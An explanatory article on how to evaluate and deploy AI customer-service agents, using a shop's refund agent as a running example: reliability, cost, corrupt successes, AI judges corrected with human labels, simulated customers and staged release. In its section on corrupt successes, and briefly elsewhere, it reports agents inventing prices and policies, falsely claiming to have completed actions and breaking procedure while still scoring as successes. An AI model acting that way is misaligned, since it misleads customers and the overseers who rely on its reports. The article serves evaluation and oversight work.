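The argument for putting accuracy first is that most other qualities depend on it. A fast, cheap and polite agent is no use to a customer if it refunds the wrong order. An agent that was always right would also be consistent and never make an expensive mistake. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, accept this argument for a perfect agent, but real agents still make mistakes, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may fail unpredictably, while the other may always fail on the same few kinds of request, which a shop can send to its staff instead.

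The argument for requiring a minimum accuracy is that an agent below some level creates more work than it saves. Suppose each correct refund saves the shop $5 of staff time and each wrong one costs it $40. An agent with accuracy *a* is worth using only if 5*a* > 40(1 − *a*), or *a* is above about 89%. If a wrong refund cost $500, the minimum would be about 99%. The minimum also depends on whether anyone checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone.

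The case for treating accuracy as one factor among several is that agents with similar accuracy can differ greatly in other ways. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested agents on scientific data analysis. GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. A scientist who has to check every result anyway might reasonably choose o4-mini. The danger is that a low price could lead the shop to accept mistakes it never should.

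### What researchers and companies do

Researchers measure technical performance far more often than anything else. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 academic and industry papers from January 2023 to April 2025 and recorded which kinds of measure each used.

| Kind of measure | Share of papers |
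|---|---|
| Technical performance, such as accuracy and speed | 83% |
| Safety and governance | 53% |
| Human-centred, such as trust and ease of use | 30% |
| Economic, such as cost savings | 30% |
| Both technical and human-centred | 15% |
| Any measurement over a long period | 5% |

The 83% includes papers that reported any technical measure, even if they measured only speed, so it isn't the share that measured accuracy. Measuring accuracy often also doesn't mean that researchers consider it most important, since accuracy is easier to measure automatically than trust. The percentages are also rough. The review reports technical measures in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers, but the overall figure of 83% can't be lower than both if every paper belongs to one group or the other.

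Jafari Meimandi and colleagues argue that this imbalance leads companies to deploy agents that do well in tests and then disappoint. But several of their examples are ordinary mistakes. Air Canada's assistant gave a customer incorrect fare guidance, and a tribunal held the airline liable. A McDonald's ordering system added 260 Chicken McNuggets to an order. These examples are good reasons to doubt that accuracy in a test will carry over to real customers, but they don't make accuracy less important.

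Companies that run agents seem to rely less on accuracy figures. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilot use. Fifteen of the teams had no set of test tasks with expected results and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and trials that compared versions of the agent. Among the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% had people check the agent's work, 52% used AI judges and 42% used rule-based checks.

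When the survey also asked about priorities in development, 38% of respondents put core technical performance first (reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more work), 17% put compliance first and 3% governance. In the interviews, teams said that even an expensive model cost little compared with the experts whose time it saved, so they chose models mainly by how well they worked.

Yet these teams limited what their agents could do instead of waiting for near-perfect accuracy. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and some of the interviewed teams only let agents read data or suggest actions for an expert to approve. This is closest to setting a minimum accuracy that is lower where people supervise more closely. The survey can't show that this approach works best, because it left out agents that never reached a pilot and drew heavily on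 the researchers' professional networks.

Regulators also leave the choice open. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, but El Filali and Bedar point out that it gives little guidance on what the evaluation should involve.

### Success on every run

Two agents with 90% accuracy can differ greatly in how consistently they pass the same task. To measure this, an evaluator can run each task *k* times and count it as a success only if all *k* runs pass. If *p* is the agent's success rate on a task and its runs are independent, the chance of passing all *k* is *p*ᵏ. The agent's score, usually written pass^*k*, is the average of *p*ᵏ across the tasks.

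The table shows three agents that are each right 90% of the time. The last column gives Rabanser and colleagues' measure of consistency, the average of (2*p* − 1)² across tasks, where *p* is the agent's pass rate on a task. A task contributes 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes half the time.

| Success rate on each task | Passes all 8 runs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
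| 90% on every task | 43% | 0.64 |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 58% | 0.68 |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 1.00 |

The shop therefore can't work out the eight-run figure by raising its overall accuracy to the eighth power. It has to repeat the tasks.

The last agent in the table could be a better choice for the shop than a more accurate one, because the shop could find the requests that always fail and give them to staff. An agent that is right 91% of the time on every task would be more accurate, but it would pass all eight runs on only 47% of tasks, and the shop would never know which customers to protect from its mistakes.

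Consistency matters more when the same job has to work every day than when each customer needs only one refund. With single refunds, all three agents in the table would get about 10 in every 100 wrong, and customers don't care whether the agent would have succeeded on another attempt. Consistency can't replace accuracy, because an agent that failed every task would get a perfect consistency score.

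Agents can become more accurate without becoming more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. They used GAIA, a test of general assistant work, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which another group had found errors. Over that period, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, a combined score for consistency, robustness and how well agents can predict their own success. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study used only one scaffold for each benchmark, so other software might give different results.

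### How much a mistake costs

An accuracy score gives every failure the same weight, whether the agent misspells a name or pays a stranger. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as harmless and a few as catastrophic, so the number of failures can be a poor guide to the damage they do.

Suppose the shop can choose between two agents. Agent A attempts every task, while agent B hands some to staff. A mistake costs $500, a handover costs $20 of staff time, and staff always get the task right.

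| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92% | 88% |
| Handed over | 0% | 10% |
| Wrong | 8% | 2% |
| Expected loss per task | 0.08 × $500 = $40 | 0.02 × $500 + 0.10 × $20 = $12 |

Agent B is less accurate but costs the shop much less. The answer depends on the price of a mistake, though. The two agents are equal when a mistake costs *L* and

0.08*L* = 0.02*L* + 0.10 × 20

which gives an *L* of about $33. If mistakes cost less than that, the shop should choose agent A. A mistaken $40 refund is only slightly above the line, so for the toaster and the kettle the two agents would be almost equally good.

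Agent B is useful only because it hands over the right tasks. It could be Agent A with an added rule for doubtful cases. To match the figures in the table, the rule would have to hand over 10 tasks in every 100, including six of the eight that A gets wrong. If B picked those 10 tasks at random, it would still get 7.2% of all tasks wrong, and the expected loss would fall only from $40 to $38.

Rabanser and colleagues tested this ability by asking agents how confident they were after each task. Recent agents' stated confidence matches their average success rate more closely than earlier agents' did. But a handover rule only works if an agent is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Agents have generally improved at this on the airline tasks, but not noticeably on GAIA. The shop should test this on its own requests before relying on handovers.

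Ranking agents by accuracy can also penalize them for declining to answer when they are uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues (2025) found that one benchmark's instruction not to guess lowered the accuracy of some models, including Claude Opus 4.1. These models sometimes found the right information but were uncertain that it was enough, so they declined to answer when a guess would have scored higher. The same study found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card, which matters far more to a customer than a missing answer.

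Expected loss can hide rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues' safety score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a severe violation in 1%. They leave safety out of their overall average so that good results elsewhere can't hide poor safety, and they treat any decline in safety as a separate constraint. Since the safety score is itself an average, the shop should also set limits on particular actions, such as sending money to someone whose identity the agent hasn't checked.

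### The right result by the wrong procedure

An agent can leave the database in the correct state after misinforming the customer or skipping a required step. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this a corrupt success. They ran three models four times on each of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. GPT-5 then judged the transcripts on six points:

- whether the agent's actions followed the policy
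- whether it described the policy correctly
- whether it did what it claimed to have done
- whether it reported prices, dates and other data correctly
- whether it respected the customer's wishes
- whether it answered every question.

A success survived only if it passed all six.

| Model | Tasks | Original success rate | After the six checks | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
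| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The wide range, from 27% to 78%, mostly reflects differences between the models. Mistral often invented prices, confirmation numbers and flight details, and it reported data correctly in only 45% of its airline runs, compared with 99% for GPT-5. Mistral beat Kimi on the retail tasks before the checks but fell well behind after them. Requiring four successes in a row lowered the scores further. GPT-5 fell from 58% to 24% on retail tasks, and neither of the other models scored above 6% on either set of tasks.

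Not all of the 27% to 78% of successes that failed a check involved a forbidden action. In the airline successes that failed, actions against policy made up 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the model. Most of the others were false statements or promises the agent didn't keep. Any single violation, however minor, disqualified a run. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk.

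The judge may also have scored GPT-5 too leniently, since the judge was itself GPT-5. Cao and colleagues manually reviewed all 131 airline successes that the judge had rejected and agreed with at least 93.8% of the rejections for each model, which is good evidence that the judge wrongly rejected few successes. But they didn't review the successes that the judge had accepted, so GPT-5's true rate could be higher than 27%.

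The choice of rules can make the problem look larger or smaller. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs (83%) with perfect τ²-Bench scores. All the runs used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model. One common violation was writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message. The instructions forbade this, but a customer might never notice it. Inventing a refund policy is far more serious, yet each would count as one violation.

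A success can be doubtful even if the agent broke no customer-service rule. Sediqin and colleagues examined 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam and checked whether the benchmark's own checker would pass the work again, whether the agent had really computed its answer, whether its claim to have finished was true, and whether repeated runs gave a similar score. Only 19 of the 84 passes (22.6%) met all four conditions. On Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 passes met them, and the rest fell short mainly because their results were unstable.

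### Cost beside accuracy

Developers can often raise an agent's accuracy by paying for more attempts. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued that an accuracy figure was therefore hard to interpret without a cost. They cited AlphaCode, a programming system whose success rate rose from almost zero with one attempt to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million.

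They then compared published coding agents with simpler methods on 164 short programming problems. One simple method called GPT-4 up to five times, with more randomness each time, until its code passed the example tests. An elaborate agent called LATS cost more than 50 times as much but was not significantly more accurate. Researchers who looked only at accuracy could easily have credited the elaborate design for gains that came from repeated attempts.

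Retrying works best when the agent can check its answer before anyone uses it, as it can with example tests. The shop's agent has no such test for a letter, and it can't issue a refund several times and keep the best result.

Several leaderboards now report cost beside performance. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* lists two agents that scored 56% on τ-bench's airline tasks; one cost $42.11 to run and the other $11.36. Princeton has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which tests agents in unfamiliar interactive environments, plots score against cost per task and shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

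Arena, which ranks agents using data from real users' sessions, also reports the cost per task. It counts at most the first three tasks in each session. Later tasks cost more because the model has to process a longer conversation, so including them would make a model look more expensive just because people chose to use it for longer.

These comparisons often highlight the agents on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other agent beats on both cost and performance. The shop can usually ignore the rest, but it still has to decide how much to pay for another percentage point of accuracy.

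To decide whether a more accurate agent is worth a higher price, a business needs to know what a mistake costs. On the 50 tasks of the airline test, the two agents on Princeton's leaderboard cost about 84 and 23 cents per task. If a mistake costs $500, the difference of about 60 cents is worth paying for an improvement in accuracy of just 0.12 percentage points. If a mistake costs $40, the improvement would have to be 1.5 points. Where mistakes are expensive, the price of running an agent will rarely determine the choice. This fits what the teams in Pan and colleagues' interviews said.

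### Can one definition of success cover everything?

Someone who puts accuracy first could reply that all these problems come from a poor definition of success. The shop could count a run as correct only if the agent refunds the right order, checks the customer's identity, tells the truth and spends less than 50 cents. It could also require the agent to succeed eight times in a row.

Much of this is sensible. An agent that pays a refund to a stranger or invents a policy in a letter hasn't succeeded in any useful sense. But people who disagreed about priorities will now disagree about what the definition should include. Calling the result "accuracy" doesn't settle whether a cheap agent that makes a few more mistakes is better than an expensive one that makes fewer.

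A single number also doesn't show why an agent failed. Suppose two agents both score 88% by the shop's new definition. In the remaining 12% of runs, the first refunds the wrong order, while the second does everything correctly but spends 55 cents. The shop would want to fix the first agent's judgment but might just raise the second agent's budget. Different violations need different remedies too. In Cao and colleagues' airline runs, GPT-5 sometimes promised an action and then didn't carry it out, which a program could detect, while Kimi more often misdescribed the policy.

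Handovers fit badly into a pass-or-fail definition of accuracy. If the shop counts them as failures, agent B looks worse than agent A even though B loses less money. If it counts them as successes, an agent that hands over every request will score 100%. If the definition also includes cost, an agent's "accuracy" could rise when its provider cuts prices, even though its work hasn't changed.

Sediqin and colleagues avoid some of these problems by reporting each of their four checks separately, as well as whether a run passed them all. The shop could do the same, and set firm limits on the few actions it will never accept and a minimum accuracy based on the cost of mistakes. It could then compare the agents that meet these requirements on price, handovers and any further gains in accuracy. Accuracy would still count early in the decision, but a lead of one or two points, which may be smaller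 than the score's margin of error, would not settle it alone.

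## How can the two kinds of score be combined to support a decision?

The shop can combine the two kinds of score by using a program to check the conditions that every acceptable run must meet, and a jury to score only what the program can't check. A good score from the jury never makes up for a failed condition.

### Conditions first, marks second

The shop starts by writing down what must be true whenever the agent refunds the kettle, and what happens if it isn't.

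| Condition | What it protects | If the run fails it |
|---|---|---|
| The kettle refund totals $40 and the toaster refund $0 | The result | Reject the run |
| No other order or customer record has changed | The result | Reject the run |
| The agent verified the customer's identity before paying | The procedure | Reject the run |
| The letter gives the kettle's order number and the amount | The result | Reject the run |
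| The letter is a PDF | The packaging | Convert the file and carry on |

Sediqin and colleagues sort the checks inside a benchmark's scoring program in a similar way. If a run fails several checks, the most serious one determines the verdict. A packaging failure alone may not count against the agent if the work itself was right.

If the shop instead gave one point for each condition and five for the letter's quality, an agent that paid a stranger and wrote an excellent letter would score 9 out of 10.

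Some conditions are factual but hard for a program to check alone. For instance, a program can't easily pick the promised date out of the letter's free text to see whether the policy allows it. The shop can ask three jurors which date the letter promises, take the answer that at least two of them give, and have a program compare it with the policy. Sediqin and colleagues similarly have AI models label the evidence by majority vote, then use fixed rules to turn the labels into verdicts. The jurors can still misread the letter, but its charm is less likely to influence them.

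*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) also argues for putting fixed checks around an AI judge when agents improve themselves. Its evidence is limited because a model supplied the reference scores for 39 of its 54 code-quality directories, and all its agents and judges came from one model family.

### When a condition is wrong

Fixed conditions can be wrong. If the condition for the shop task had required a single $40 payment, the program would have rejected an agent that paid $20 twice, and a jury with the power to overrule the program would have passed that run. But the same jury would also have passed the airline agent that politely cancelled a reservation against the rules.

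A safer remedy is to audit rejected runs. Suppose staff read 50 of them, chosen at random, and find ten good ones, all with split payments. The shop should then change the condition and rescore every agent's runs. If a jury made exceptions instead, only the agents that write persuasively would benefit.

Staff should also read some accepted runs. When Sediqin and colleagues reran a benchmark's own scoring program on saved work, they found both wrong passes and wrong failures, including recorded passes that the program now scored as zero.

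A failed condition can also send a real customer's case to a member of staff instead of ruling out a refund. The staff member can then make the "reasonable exceptions" that the policy allows and a program can't anticipate.

### Correcting an AI jury with human labels

Suppose 10,000 runs meet all the conditions, and an AI jury passes the letters in 82% of them. The shop wants to know what its experts would have said but can't afford to have them read every letter. It draws 200 letters at random for the experts to judge. The jury passes 80% of this sample and the experts pass 70%, so the jury is too generous by 10 percentage points. The corrected estimate is

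82% − (80% − 70%) = 72%

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in *Science* in 2023. It gives 72% instead of the experts' 70% because the jury scored the sample slightly lower than the full set, which suggests that the sample was slightly unrepresentative by chance.

How much the jury helps depends on where the two sets of verdicts differ. Suppose the 200 letters divide like this:

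| | Experts pass | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Jury passes** | 132 | 28 |
| **Jury fails** | 8 | 32 |

If *N* is the number of letters that only the jury judged and *n* the number that the experts judged too, the variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(jury's verdicts)/*N* + Var(jury's verdict − experts' verdict)/*n*

The first term is tiny here because *N* is so large. The second term gives a 95% interval of about 66% to 78%, compared with 64% to 76% for the experts' verdicts alone. Adding the 10,000 jury verdicts narrows the interval by only about a tenth.

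The shop can get a slightly better estimate by giving the jury less weight. A refinement called PPI++ uses the data to estimate the best weight, which ranges from 0 for a useless jury to 1 for an excellent one. Here the weight is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 71% and an interval of about 66% to 77%.

The correction depends on three assumptions. The experts' sample must be random, because a sample drawn from complaints would make the jury look worse than it is. The same jury, with the same instructions, must judge both sets. The experts must judge by the standard the shop cares about, since the result includes any mistakes they make.

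The sample must also be large enough. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the basic correction is unbiased for a sample of any size, but an unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Eyre and Madras found that with very few labels the method could do worse than ignoring the judge. The software that paper describes, evalstats, therefore doesn't report judge statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. Fifteen is a bare minimum, because with 15 expert verdicts and a 70% pass rate, the margin of error on the experts' verdicts alone would be more than 20 percentage points either way.

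Old labels can mislead if the work changes. In the table, the jury passes 94% of the letters that experts consider good and 47% of those they consider bad. If only half of next month's letters were good, the jury would pass about 70% of them. Subtracting the old 10-point correction would give an estimate of 60%, but the true figure would be 50%.

The shop could instead get the right answer here by correcting for the 94% and 47% directly, using the earlier formula for a checker's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds its method on these two rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers an estimator that stays unbiased when the labelled work differs from the rest, under an assumption that for the shop would mean the jury treats good and bad letters as it did before. That could fail if next month's bad letters are bad in a new way,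 so a fresh random sample is safer.

These corrections do not fix individual verdicts. The jury passed 160 letters in the sample, but the experts would have stopped 28 of them, and the 72% figure cannot be used to identify which ones.

### How many human labels can a jury save?

The number of expert labels saved depends on the correlation *ρ* between the jury's verdicts and the experts'. Even with unlimited jury verdicts, the combined estimate is at most as precise as one from 1/(1 − *ρ*²) times as many expert labels alone. In the example, *ρ* is about 0.55, so 200 expert labels combined with jury verdicts give at most the precision of about 285 expert labels.

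*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased method can beat this limit if the verdicts are pass or fail and the labels come from a simple random sample. It also proves that the multiplier can't exceed 2 when the judge is no better at judging than the agent is at its task. If an agent writes good letters 90% of the time and an AI judge agrees with experts on 85% of all the letters, the shop would still need at least half as many expert labels as it would without the judge.

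The 85% agreement is less useful than it sounds, because a judge that passed everything would agree with the experts 90% of the time. A judge whose verdicts match the experts' only by chance doesn't reduce the number of expert labels needed, even if it has no bias on average.

The savings were often smaller in practice. On MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots' replies, Dorner and colleagues found multipliers above 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Judges that gave probabilities instead of plain verdicts did somewhat better. The limit of 2 doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. For example, checking whether a letter gives an arrival date is easier than writing a good letter, so a jury may save more labels on that question than on overall quality.

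The shop needs separate expert labels for each agent it compares, because a jury can score one agent too high and another too low. When Dorner and colleagues graded ten leading models on MMLU using the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of the questions, the ranking changed drastically. A model that is better than the judge is marked wrong when it correctly answers a question the judge got wrong.

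The same problem arises when the jury chooses between pairs of letters. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that such choices alone can't separate an item's quality from the judge's taste in presentation, however many choices the evaluator collects. The evaluator can use a few trusted labels to test whether the two have been separated correctly. If the shop controls the layout, it can also show the jury the same letter in two formats and measure the effect of the format directly.

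### When should a person decide?

The shop can use a corrected average to help choose an agent, but to decide whether today's letter can go out, it needs a rule for sending individual cases to staff.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, let an AI judge decide only when it is confident enough. To measure confidence, they show the model several of one person's past verdicts and have it predict the next, then repeat this with other people's verdicts. If the predictions differ, confidence is low. They use this method rather than asking the model how sure it is because models overestimate how often people will agree with them. A cheap model tries each case first and passes the doubtful ones to a stronger model. If the strongest model is also unsure, the system gives no verdict. At the shop, those cases would go to staff.

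Jung and colleagues use human labels to set the confidence threshold. They start with a very strict one and relax it as long as a cautious upper estimate of the disagreement with people stays below a chosen limit. In one test on real chatbot conversations, they used 500 labelled cases and aimed for 85% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it decided every case. The method decided 63% of the cases and reached the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials, in line with its design. When they set GPT-4's threshold without the cautious estimate, it reached the target in only 54% of trials.

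With 10,000 letters, a method like this might decide 6,300 and leave 3,700 for staff. A guarantee of 85% agreement would still allow about 950 of the 6,300 verdicts to differ from those people would have given. The guarantee also applies only to cases like the labelled ones. It held for answers from models that were not in the labelled set, but a new kind of complaint could be a bigger change than a new model.

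Disagreement between jurors can help identify errors, but it won't reveal all of them, because AI jurors often make the same mistakes. Suppose a jury splits on 1,000 letters and unanimously passes another 9,000, and staff find that 40% of the split letters and 4% of the unanimous ones are bad. That makes 400 bad letters in the first group and 360 in the second, so sending only the split letters to staff would miss almost half of the bad ones.

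Zhou and Lin's test, which uses known false claims, can show the shop when its jury's passes need a second check against a reference. On a control set where the test found no serious problem, letting about 28% of claims skip this check raised the rate of false acceptance by only 0.4 percentage points. The shop could give its jury the refund policy for the second check, but it should test this first, since one of Im's judges became far too strict when given the policy.

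The shop should therefore send staff the runs that fail a condition, the letters on which the jury is split or unsure, any refund large enough that a mistake would be expensive, and a random sample of everything else.

### From simulated customers to real ones

These figures describe only the requests and customers in the test. A good score on refunds for broken kettles is weak evidence that the agent will handle warranty claims well, and a customer who writes in fragments may confuse an agent that handles tidy messages well. Simulated customers also differ from real ones.

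In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested the same GPT-4o agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. This difference of nearly 9 points could reverse many comparisons between agents.

They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, based on the agent's success rate with a simulated customer, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The table compares two groups of Americans, Black speakers of African American Vernacular English and white speakers of Standard American English. The last column shows the average gap, across the six levels, between the agent's success rates with simulated customers and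 with real people.

| Customers | Agent's success rate | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 50% | – |
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

The simulation was right overall for the first group only because errors at different levels cancelled out. For the second group, it also overstated the agent's success by about 11 points. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with the first group and 33.4% with the second, although the second included only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

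Some of the gap at each level is probably an artefact. The agent may just have been unlucky when it failed a task five times in a row, so the task will tend to look easier when anyone tries it again. This effect can't explain the difference between the two groups, because both drew their tasks from the same 18.

A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), had 451 people play the customer across all 165 of τ-bench's tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators made the tasks easier because they were too cooperative, gave all their details at once and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

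Yet some simulators predicted the agent's results fairly well. On a similar measure of the average gap, groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 points, while GPT-4o differed from people by 9.6 and GPT-5.1 by 17.2. The shop might therefore find a simulator good enough to estimate success rates, but it has to compare the simulator with people to know.

Simulated customers were worse at giving opinions. GPT-5.1's overall ratings of the agent were too high by 18% of the scale, so the shop shouldn't use simulated customers as the jury. Zhou and colleagues also found that τ-bench's database check had little relation to how people rated the service, which is a good reason to report both kinds of score.

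It can correct for simulation much as it corrects for the jury, by having real people repeat a random sample of the test conversations and measuring the difference. It should do this separately for groups of customers who write differently, because an average can hide a large error for a small group.

### Do the errors multiply?

Caban proposes a formula for the combined effect of poor tasks, unrealistic customers and unreliable scoring:

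*V*_total ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃

*V*₁ measures how well the tasks represent the intended work, *V*₂ how well simulated results match real ones, and *V*₃ how well the scores agree with a trusted standard. If the three stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of their validity, total validity is at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42. Caban presents this bound as a heuristic, not a proved theorem, and assumes that the stages fail independently.

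The result depends heavily on that assumption of independence. In a simplified version, the three stages are sound for 70, 80 and 75 runs in 100. If the faults are independent, all three stages are sound for 42 runs. But long conversations about several orders might be hard to write as tasks, simulate and judge, so faults could fall on the same runs. If they overlap completely, 70 runs are sound throughout, well above the supposed maximum of 42. If they overlap as little as possible, only 25 are. Without independence, the only upper limit that holds is 70, the figure for the weakest stage.

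Caban is concerned about a different kind of dependence. If one company's models write the tasks, play the customer and judge the result, they may share tendencies that estimates from other tests don't capture. All three values would then be too high.

The values are also hard to obtain. Caban gives τ-bench's retail tasks a *V*₁ of 0.62 because a do-nothing agent passes 38% of tasks, but that rate is from the airline tasks. The agent passes 6% of the retail tasks, which would give about 0.94 by the same reasoning. *V*₃, which Caban measures as agreement between raters, is undefined when a program does the scoring. The model is most useful as a reminder to examine all three stages, and no decision should rest on the product itself.

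### What a clean test can't exclude

Suppose the agent completes 300 independent test runs without a severe failure, such as paying a stranger. If the true rate of severe failures were *p*, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

So a failure rate of nearly 1% is still compatible with the test. At 10,000 refunds a month, that would be up to 100 severe failures. In general, a failure rate of up to about 3/*n* is compatible with *n* clean runs, so the shop would need about 3,000 clean runs to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

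Even the 1% limit depends on several assumptions. If the 300 runs were 20 requests repeated 15 times each, and each request either always or never caused a failure, the limit would be about 14%. If the checks caught only half of all severe failures, the 1% limit would double to 2%. If no test customer tried to trick the agent, the limit would not apply to customers who do.

Testing can't rule out a severe failure, so the shop should also limit the damage one could do. A program can block refunds above $100, withhold payment until the identity check is complete, and delay payments long enough for staff to stop them.

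### Releasing the agent in stages

Staged release lets the shop collect evidence from real customers while few of them depend on the agent. One possible plan is:

| Stage | What the agent does | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Proposes refunds and letters while staff do the real work | 300 varied cases without a severe failure |
| Approval | Acts only after staff approve | Staff accept the letters at the rate the shop requires |
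| Limited release | Handles 5% of requests alone, with refunds up to $100 | 3,000 cases without a severe failure |
| Wider release | Handles ordinary requests alone | No further stage, but audits continue |

If the true failure rate is 1%, limited release would cause about 5 severe failures a month instead of 100. But at 500 refunds a month, the shop would need six months to reach 3,000, so it might increase the agent's share in smaller steps.

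Each stage tests something new. During the shadow stage, customers answer the staff, so the shop doesn't learn how they would react to the agent's questions. During approval, staff may start approving letters without reading them properly. The shop can test for this by including a few letters with known mistakes and stopping them before they go out.

The shop should set the conditions for moving on before it sees the results. If it looks at the figures every week and expands after the first good week, a bad agent will eventually pass by luck.

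After release, staff should keep reading a random sample of runs. They can read more of the doubtful ones, as long as the shop weights each group by its share of all runs when it calculates the overall error rate. In the earlier example, if staff read 100 split letters and 100 unanimous ones, they would find about 44 bad letters in 200, or 22%. But unanimous letters are nine times as common, so the true share of bad letters is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 4% = 7.6%.

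The agent needs new tests when its model is updated, and the jury needs new human labels when a juror or the refund policy changes. Labels can go out of date even without such a change. Zhou and Lin found that they needed fresh labels to test the jury as the claims it judged changed.

Sampling finds common problems much faster than rare ones. If staff read 100 random letters a month, they have an 87% chance of seeing a fault that affects 2% of letters, but only about a 10% chance of seeing one that affects one in 1,000. To catch rare and serious faults, the shop has to run its program checks on every refund and investigate customers' complaints promptly.
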